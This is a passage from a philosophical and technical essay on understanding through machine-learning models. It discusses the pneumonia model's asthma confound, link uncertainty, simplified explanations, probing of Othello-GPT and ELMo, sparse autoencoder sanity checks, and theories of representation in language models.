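The model had found a real pattern, because a history of asthma did carry information about survival among patients like those in the database. A held-out test of any size would have confirmed this, since the held-out patients with asthma had also been through intensive care. Removing the asthma term would probably have made the model look slightly less accurate.

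Getting from the middle column to the right-hand one required the 1990s researchers to assume that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. That assumption, quoted in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022), was false for people with asthma. As with the mortgage models, acting on the predictions would have changed the conditions they depended on, because a hospital that sent these patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

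Whether the prediction "low risk" was false for a patient with asthma depends on what it meant. The training labels recorded whether patients died under the care they received, so the prediction was true if the labels determine its meaning. Doctors would have taken it to mean that the patient could safely go home, and in that sense it was false.

Reading the model was enough to find the asthma term. But a reader needed some medical knowledge to see that it was odd, and needed to know how hospitals treated asthma patients to explain it. Intensive care wasn't one of the 46 facts the model used, so no graph of the model could have shown it.

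Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana's team suspects that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment, but says that this needs investigating. If these patients were safer for some other reason, the terms ought to stay in the model, but the graphs would look the same whether or not treatment explains the lower risk.

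The additive model is easy to repair. Its makers can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term is probably safer than training a new model without the asthma column, because the new model could learn part of the same pattern from other facts that go with asthma, such as wheezing. If they redraw the term, doctors would have to use their judgment to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, because the database had no outcomes for asthma patients who had stayed at home.

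This kind of reading gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms, and it was about as accurate as the best of the less readable methods. Nobody could carefully study a graph for every term. The researchers suggest listing the terms for one patient at a time, starting with those that raise her risk most. For one patient, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays. This helps a doctor, but a term that lowers the risk, like the one for asthma, would be at the far end of a very long list.

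### Link uncertainty

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the natural view that a scientific model can help us understand something only if we can understand the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She thinks the usual obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

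One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses a checkerboard and two kinds of coins. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when just 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. Someone could learn the same thing by running the model in any programming language or by hand. Schelling had shown how segregation *could* arise from fairly mild preferences, which philosophers call a *how-possibly explanation*. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people really move for such reasons. Further study of the coins could not have provided that evidence, and the limited evidence that appeared in the early 1990s came from studying people.

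Sullivan thinks that details of implementation sometimes matter. A climate scientist whose model computes factorials (7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) needn't know which of two standard procedures the computer uses, because both give the same answer. But the choice would matter if it changed the model's results, and it matters to an engineer who wants to check the calculation halfway through, which only one of the procedures allows. Sullivan also thinks that we could understand very little with a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs. Someone who saw only mixed boards going into Schelling's model and segregated ones coming out wouldn't learn that preferences had anything to do with the segregation.

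She thinks we know more than this about neural networks. Their makers know how they trained and tested them, and heat maps can help them rule out networks that rely on the wrong cues. She considers such rough knowledge enough to "open the door" to understanding, and thinks that whether we get any further depends on the link.

She applies this to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to help predict 78 conditions. One of its makers said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It was good at predicting schizophrenia but surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its makers hypothesized that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests didn't help identify the people who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than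 the diseases. The pneumonia model similarly tracked the decision to send asthma patients to intensive care.

### Moles and faces

To separate the effects of opacity and link uncertainty, Sullivan compares two neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One of them, from 2017, classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or a healthy mole, and its makers claimed that it did better than dermatologists. The other, from 2018, classifies people as gay or straight from photographs of their faces. When it had five pictures of each person and had to say which of two people was gay, it was right 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. (These are AUC figures, so they don't mean that it would be right about 91 per cent of the men in a crowd.)

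Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide which moles to biopsy largely by looking at them. Sullivan concludes that the skin network can help doctors understand, and explain to patients, why a particular mole needs attention, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The network can also find new visual patterns for researchers to investigate. Its makers trained it mainly on white skin, so the understanding it gives is limited to patients with similar skin.

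The researchers who built the face network hoped it would support a theory that exposure to certain hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But all the pictures came from dating websites, and the researchers acknowledged that the network used people's grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan adds that much of the existing research counts against the theory. So the network may show that one can guess something about people from their dating photographs, but it doesn't help anyone understand why some people are gay. Sullivan thinks that if there had been good evidence for the link, the same network could have provided that understanding, even though it would have been just as opaque.

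Both networks are opaque, so opacity can't be the whole problem. But the comparison doesn't quite show that researchers can ignore a network's internals. They could tell that the link was broken in the face network only because they knew the network responded to grooming. Suppose that dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a worrying mole before photographing it, and that a skin network learns to detect rulers. What doctors know about moles and cancer would still be true, but it would give no support to that network. Judging whether the medical evidence applies requires knowing at least roughly what the network responds to. Sullivan accepts this, which is why she requires the heat maps.

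### Red ink and subway lines

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, think that Sullivan's term "implementation" covers too much. The colour of a map's ink doesn't affect how good the map is, but the connections it shows between places do. They think that much of what a network learns is more like the connections than the ink. Sometimes we can ignore these details too, because an approximate account is enough, but they aren't irrelevant in the way that ink colour is. They also argue that studying a network's hidden layers directly can improve our understanding of the phenomenon by showing how the network organises the relevant information.

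In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply in the same volume, Sullivan agrees that a map of New York's subway has to get the connections right. She thinks it is a matter of implementation whether a program stores them as a drawing or as mathematical notation. But she doesn't believe there is a fixed boundary between the two kinds of detail. A program that draws a map does so through smaller steps, and each has its own goal and still smaller steps that achieve it. What counts as the task at one level is part of the implementation at the level above. Whether a detail is relevant therefore depends on what we are trying to understand. Even the choice of programming language is relevant to someone who wants to know why a program keeps crashing.

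This answers the objection as a point about definitions, but it makes her original claim weaker than it first sounds. If any detail can become relevant when the question changes, we can't say in advance that a network's weights are irrelevant to understanding a disease. Sullivan says she never meant to specify how much detail we need. In her reply, she mainly asks how to reduce link uncertainty, which includes asking "which aspects of how the model works need to be known", and someone who reverse-engineers networks could agree with that.

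Shech and Tamir also distinguish two ways a link can fail. Either the evidence doesn't support the pattern, or the data and the model don't properly represent what we want to understand. Sullivan uses the pneumonia network to illustrate the second. The pattern was real, since asthma patients did die less often. But the network represented the risk of death *with* the treatment hospitals gave, and the doctors wanted to know who needed that treatment.

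### A real pattern with an unknown cause

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the term puts the uncertainty in the wrong place. Schelling invented his rule and then had to look for evidence that it applied to actual people. A machine-learning model starts from data about the world, so it already has an empirical basis. According to Jensen, we don't know what causes the patterns it finds, and she calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. She proposes treating such models as *phenomenological* models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it. A simple example is a tide table worked out from old records, without any theory of the moon's gravity. She also thinks Sullivan overstates how much these models explain, and so leads us to expect too much from them.

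This fits the asthma case well in one respect. The researchers had thousands of records to support the link between asthma and survival, but the records didn't contain the reason for it. Once the researchers knew that the asthma patients had received intensive care, they could see that the link wouldn't hold for patients treated at home.

However, knowing the mechanism behind a pattern is different from knowing where the pattern holds. If a study had found that asthma patients treated at home often died, doctors would have known not to rely on the model, even if nobody could explain why asthma patients did so well in hospital. Researchers might also know exactly how intensive care saves asthma patients but be unsure whether a particular hospital still sends them there. Jensen's term better describes the gap in our understanding of why these patients survived, while Shech and Tamir's failure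 of representation seems closer to the risk of using the model on patients at home.

### Understanding through a simplified explanation

The additive model can be read directly. When a network can't be, engineers sometimes build a second, simpler model to explain what it does. LIME, for example, can make many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, run the network on all of them, and fit a weighted sum to the results. For a 70-year-old with asthma, the sum might show that asthma lowered her predicted risk a lot and that her age raised it a little.

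Critics say that such explanations are only rationalisations, because the simple sum works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives different predictions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists routinely use inaccurate models. Physicists, for example, can calculate a planet's orbit and understand it better by treating the planet as a single point. A simplified explanation of a network can likewise leave out or distort most of what the network does and still give someone a genuine understanding of why it made a particular prediction.

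That seems right in principle, but what the simplification leaves out matters. Treating a planet as a point is harmless because its size hardly affects its orbit. But suppose the pneumonia network lowered the predicted risk of asthma patients only if they were under 60. An explanation fitted to a 75-year-old would show that asthma made no difference. An inspector who assumed this was true of everyone, not just of patients like her, would miss the dangerous pattern. Engineers can guard against this by fitting explanations to many different patients and checking them against the network itself.

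A good simplified explanation of the 1990s neural networks would probably have exposed the asthma problem, if the method had existed then. The researchers would still have had a suspicious pattern and no account of its cause, as they did with the readable rule.

Fleisher also uses "link uncertainty" in a different sense from Sullivan's. For him, it means that we don't know which features of the world a network's components track. Looking inside the network is an obvious way to reduce that uncertainty, but Sullivan's sense concerns the evidence for the link, and there looking inside can at most show us what we need evidence about. Fleisher thinks that even if we knew what all the components tracked, the network would still be partly opaque, because those features would probably be too complicated for us to understand.

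### Whether more evidence would have been enough

Suppose the researchers of the 1990s had never read any of their models and had only looked for evidence about the link. The most direct evidence would have come from a clinical trial in which doctors used the predictions to decide whom to admit, and the project hoped to run one. But a trial of an uncorrected model could have revealed the problem through the deaths of asthma patients whom doctors had sent home. The researchers kept the neural networks out of the trial to avoid this kind of harm.

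Someone could have found this out more safely, and without a model, by asking doctors whether any group of pneumonia patients got special treatment, or by comparing the death rates of patients with and without asthma in the records. But they would first have had to think of asthma, or go through all 46 facts and then perhaps the 1,035 pairs of them. Simple comparisons can also mislead. If the asthma patients were younger than the rest, fewer of them might have died for that reason alone, and a model that took age into account might have given asthma no weight. Evidence about patients can therefore reveal a pattern without showing whether a model relies on it.

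Without reading the weights, the researchers could have checked whether the network treated asthma as protective. They could have changed the entry for asthma from "no" to "yes" in some patients' records and seen whether the predicted risk fell. This is like pasting a tag onto a picture of a car. The test uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it isn't implementation-level inspection, but it still studies the model rather than the link. For asthma, it would have worked as well as reading the rule.

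The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight, and they were willing to go ahead with that model. They knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind there might be. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Sullivan compares two equally opaque classifiers that differ in their links. Here, the models came from the same kind of data and relied on the same assumption about treatment at home, and the researchers chose between them by how well people could read them.

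Sullivan could reply that her claim was about using a model to understand a disease, which is different from using the model safely. She could also say that reading the logistic regression model was a way of reducing link uncertainty. She gives more weight to a model's inner workings in her later paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, which argues that when mistakes would do more harm, we need more transparency about how a model works as well as stronger outside evidence for it. Caruana (2017) is stricter about medical use. In lecture slides, he argues that a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95 on its test data still wouldn't be safe to use on patients until an expert could understand and edit it.

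Sullivan seems to be right on the narrower question of why asthma patients survived. A complete account of a network's weights would have added nothing to what intensive care staff could have told the researchers. Reading mattered because the researchers learned from it what to ask. Caruana and colleagues had raised the same question about chest pain and chronic lung disease but had not answered it. To answer it, someone would have to find out how soon and how intensively hospitals had treated those patients.

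## Information read from inside language models

Caruana and colleagues could plot every term in their pneumonia model. Nobody can do that with a large language model, which may have billions of weights, so researchers often train a much smaller model, called a *probe*, to find out what the large model's activations carry information about. The information a probe finds sometimes partly explains why the language model's outputs are informative, but activations can also carry information that has no effect on the outputs.

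### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network's activations carry information about which words are nouns. They run the network on thousands of sentences with the nouns already marked. For each word, they record the activations at one layer, say 512 numbers, and whether the word is a noun. They train the probe to predict from these numbers whether the word is a noun, without changing the network's weights, and test it on sentences it wasn't trained on.

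A *linear* probe calculates a score for each possible label and answers with the highest:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*x*₅₁₂ + *b*

Here the *x*s are the activations, and training the probe sets the *w*s and *b*. The probe works like a credit scorecard, with activations in place of facts about a borrower. A *non-linear* probe has its own middle layer of neurons, so it can pick up more complicated relationships.

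By the data-processing inequality, the activations can't carry more information about the nouns than the sentence does. A successful probe shows only that the information is still present at that layer, in a form the probe can extract.

### A network that saw only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried this on a small artificial world, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

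Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of earlier ones. Each move was a token for one of 60 squares (the four central squares start out full). The lists didn't include colours, rules or the shape of the board. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by making random legal moves.

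Memorising games can't explain the second network's success. The researchers trained a copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time. The table gives each probe's accuracy at the layer where it did best.

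| Network | Top prediction is an illegal move | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (random weights) | 93.29% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 79.6% | 98.3% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the networks did not store the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes' poor results came from the choice of labels. On the network trained on random games, a linear probe was about 75 per cent accurate when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player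 about to move.

Suppose one activation is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and another is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign. A nonlinear probe can check this by multiplying them, but a linear probe can only add, so it can't work out the colour from these two numbers. It can still tell which squares are empty. A linear probe that did that perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to what the researchers saw.

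The activations were the same in both cases, and only the labels had changed. The researchers had made the labels by replaying the games under the rules of Othello. The move lists don't show that the first player's discs are black, since they would be identical if White always went first and the two colours swapped places at the start. A probe outputs "black" because researchers trained it on labelled boards. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, studied seven language models and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching activations to the board without supervision. They also found that the models' board features were very similar. This suggests that the structure doesn't depend on one choice of labels, though the names for the colours still have to come from people.

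The probes' results are also easy to misread, because the moves determine the board completely. A large enough probe might learn Othello's rules itself and work out the board from any activations that still identify the moves. The same kind of probe got only 74.6 per cent on activations from an untrained network, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### Changing one disc

A probe's accuracy can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. To test this, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations in the middle of a calculation until the probe's answer for one square changed, say from white to black. Then they let the network finish and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

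They had to repeat the change at every later layer, because the network still had the real moves as input. In one illustrated example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour.

For an altered board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors with its activations unchanged and 0.12 with them changed. These errors come in pairs, since every illegal move in the top *N* pushes out a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network made no mistakes in at least 94 per cent of cases.

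They also tried boards that no series of legal moves could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have met such boards in training, so it can't have been recalling what usually followed them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change. They added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which cut the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, as if nobody had played on that square, cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

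This is good evidence that the network uses the information about the board to choose its moves, but it doesn't show that the network always needs a complete board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could sometimes be recovered from an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that there may be simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left, for example by checking which empty squares have opposing discs beside them. Yet changing the board information still changed the moves late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to use more than one method, much as a single small network could contain several circuits for XOR.

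The researchers also traced part of the network's representation of the board back to its weights. Some components in the first layer copy each played move to later positions in the list. The pattern they write for a played square points almost directly away from the probe's direction for "empty", with an average similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. So the weights partly explain how the network keeps track of empty squares. But the researchers needed a probe they had trained on labelled boards to recognise that direction as "empty".

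Inspecting Othello-GPT therefore explains a good deal about its outputs, as inspection did for the network that learned to add. In both cases, rules determine the relevant facts, and anyone can calculate them from the input.

### Random labels

Most probing studies concern human language, where nobody can write down exact rules. Researchers have long worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing something about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they built a *control task* by assigning each word a random part of speech, so "cat" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. These random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can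 do well only by memorising which tag goes with which word.

They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 neurons does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random answers (93.0 per cent) than with the real ones (92.3).

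Selectivity and accuracy can also rank a network's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart, which helps the probe with both sets of tags.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate probe with a prompt to the language model. This approach scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, making it the least selective method in the paper by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the measure's assumption that activations can't already encode the answers to a random task.

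The objection seems right in the statistical sense of information. Once somebody has assigned "past-tense verb" to "cat", you can infer the tag from the word. Activations that identify the word therefore also carry information about its random tag, even though nobody had invented the tags when the network was trained. Control tasks measure selectivity, which is how much more easily a probe can extract a property than an arbitrary one. This is useful, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if it does, the network might not use that information.

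### Features in an untrained network

A probe can find only the properties that researchers thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders* are meant to avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few standard patterns:

activations ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a pattern, or *feature*, and each *z* is how strongly it is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but for any one word nearly all the *z*s must be 0. This constraint might separate features that overlap because of superposition. Researchers then show a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they mark words in other passages and test whether a language model can use the description to tell which marked words the feature is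 active on.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, although one would hope to find little worth describing in a random copy. The results overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smallest models.

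The description of one feature from an untrained network began with "nouns denoting people who train others". The passages that activated it most included ones about personal trainers at a tennis club, machines for training medical staff, and running shoes. The feature responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Another feature responded to the letters "lat", as in "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov.

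Such features exist because a random network still processes the same word the same way each time, so some trace of the word remains in the activations. When the researchers replaced every occurrence of a word in the trained model's input with fresh random numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

An untrained network's activations can carry plenty of information about a text, in a form that people can name, even though its predictions of the next word are useless. Finding information inside a network therefore can't by itself explain why its outputs are informative.

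Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones, and their data suggest that they do. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The description scores did not reflect this difference. For example, one feature in the trained model was active for "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

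*SAEBench* (2025) gives a partial reply. It compares two sparse autoencoders, one trained on a trained Pythia model with a billion weights and the other on the same model before training. The autoencoder from the trained model did much better on most tests that used human labels, such as finding single features that match known concepts. It did only slightly better on the description scores, and it did worse on one test of targeted changes. The paper cautions that these tests were designed to compare autoencoders on the same model. Ordinary linear probes also do worse on an untrained model, so some of the difference may have little to do with autoencoders.

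Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of each autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed that part at random values or kept it close to them, and used trained language models, mainly one with about two billion weights.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
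| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

At least one of the partly random versions was less random than it may sound. Each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, so training could move it a long way towards a real feature.

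The researchers' other experiment doesn't depend on this. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well using features other than the ones they were built from.

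The last row of the table is the most troubling for anyone who relies on interventions. A successful intervention shows that the activations affect the output, but many sets of directions may produce the same effect, and they needn't match the features the network uses. The Othello experiments are less open to this problem because their claim was about particular squares, and the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should follow from each change.

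### Carrying, using and misrepresenting

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned these distinctions into a test. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), she suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

1. It carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
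3. It is possible, at least in principle, for it to misrepresent the property.

She presents these as building blocks that different theories of representation can share, rather than as a theory of her own.

Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this with Harding's methods, researchers would first train a probe for parts of speech. They would then remove that information from the activations, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the model got worse at judging grammar in general. Finally, they would change the activations for "waltzes" so that they encoded a noun instead of a verb. If the model then labeled the sentence grammatical, that would support the explanation.

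The third condition explains mistakes, as the second explains successes. In Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. The cause may be a fault inside the system or a change in the inputs since training. Li and colleagues deliberately caused such an error in Othello-GPT by altering the activations for one square, so that the network treated a white disc as black and chose its moves accordingly. One could also look for natural errors in the version trained on championship games, by correcting the activations for a single square whenever the network predicted an illegal move.

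Someone who looks only inside the system can't fully establish any of the three conditions. To show that activations carry information about nouns, she needs to know which words are nouns. She can partly establish the second condition by changing certain activations and observing that the output changes. But to say that the system is using information about nouns, she has to know that the change matches what nouns would do, and to say that this information helps with the task, she has to know what the task is. For the third, she has to compare the activations with the facts and find a mismatch. In Othello, she can get all the facts by replaying the moves, but for a claim about the weather or a company's debts, she would have to look elsewhere.

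In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives a different list of conditions, none of them about error. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. He compares such a state to a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to someone who uses it only to find her way. If she could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, she wouldn't be exploiting its information about streets.

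Yetman also rejects the idea that representation has to lead to success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. This seems right, and it fits with Harding's third condition. Harding is concerned with errors in the map, whereas Yetman's traveller misreads an accurate one. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that someone got lost. Similarly, a language model's wrong answer might come from activations that misrepresent the input or from later layers that mishandle accurate activations, and changing the activations is a way to find out which.

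Some recent work on larger models trains probes on the results of tests of whether a model uses the information in its activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers patched activations from a model's written-out reasoning into its calculations. This sometimes recovered the answer, and they trained probes to predict when it would. Because the labels come from an intervention, a good probe provides some evidence about what the activations do.

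Patches worked more often at earlier reasoning steps than at later ones, so a probe might have succeeded from a step's position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among steps at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the layers they focused on outperformed their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for a Llama model with eight billion weights and 0.263 for a Qwen model with seven billion. The probes were therefore picking up differences between states at the same position. But the labels recorded only whether a patch had worked, so we can't tell from the probes' success what those differences are about.

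### Text or the world

Yetman leaves open whether language models represent only features of text or also features of the world that the text describes. This is a large gap in explaining why their outputs are informative.

Suppose a language model summarises local news, and a probe on its activations detects without error whether a report says that a certain bridge is open. The bridge is open on half of all days. If the reports are right nine times out of ten, the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether the bridge is open. If the reporters decide what to write by tossing a coin, the activations carry none. The weights, the activations and the probe's accuracy could be the same in both cases, because the only difference is how accurate the reports are, which is a fact outside the model, as it was for the two towns that shared a scorecard.

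Someone who knows that the probe works, and that the model uses what the probe finds, can explain how the model gets from the report to its summary. To explain why the summary is reliable about the bridge, she has to add that the reporters went and looked at it. Many of a language model's answers depend on its training text rather than on a report in its prompt, so explaining why those answers are reliable has to include the many people who wrote that text and what they knew.

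This still concerns information in the statistical sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers theories on which a state represents something because it carries information about it. If such a theory is true, probes are directly relevant to what a model's states represent, and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Such a theory needs a looser notion of information than Dretske's strict one, which leaves no room for misrepresentation.

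Many philosophers think that content also requires a function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock warmed by the sun. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière combine these ideas to address what they call the *vector grounding problem*, which is how a network that has received only text could have internal states that are about things in the world. They argue that the states need a suitable causal connection to those things, which can run through the people who wrote the text, and a history that gave the states the function of carrying information about those things. They think some models meet both requirements without a camera or a body, particularly models trained further on people's ratings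 of their answers. Like anchoring by training, this is a form of externalism, but on this view even unlabelled states in the middle of a network can have content.

Such an account gives a sensible result for untrained networks. The feature for "trainers" carries information, but no training gave it a function, so it represents nothing. In Othello-GPT, training favoured weights that kept track of the board because this helped to predict legal moves. It is less clear, on this account, what the activations represent, since the 20 million random games involved no physical board. They may represent the board that the generating program kept in its memory, or only which moves may follow which, and the experiments are consistent with both.

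In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what it would take to go from mechanisms to content in general. He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. An ambitious version, which he calls *thought logging*, would keep a running record of a system's attitudes. Keeping this record would require a *psychosemantics*, a theory of what mental states mean and under what conditions a system has a given attitude.

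Two people with different theories of content could write different logs for the same network, even if they agreed about every weight and activation. At a certain point in an Othello game, someone who accepts a purely informational theory might log "E6 is black", while someone who thinks that content requires contact with actual boards would log nothing about E6. More probing wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both can accept any probe result.

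Chalmers nevertheless expects interpretability research to help philosophers develop better theories, and some of the results above already raise problems for existing ones. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, then a network with random weights represents trainers, and ELMo's activations represent tags that Hewitt and Liang assigned at random. A defender of that theory would have to accept both conclusions or add a condition about use or history.
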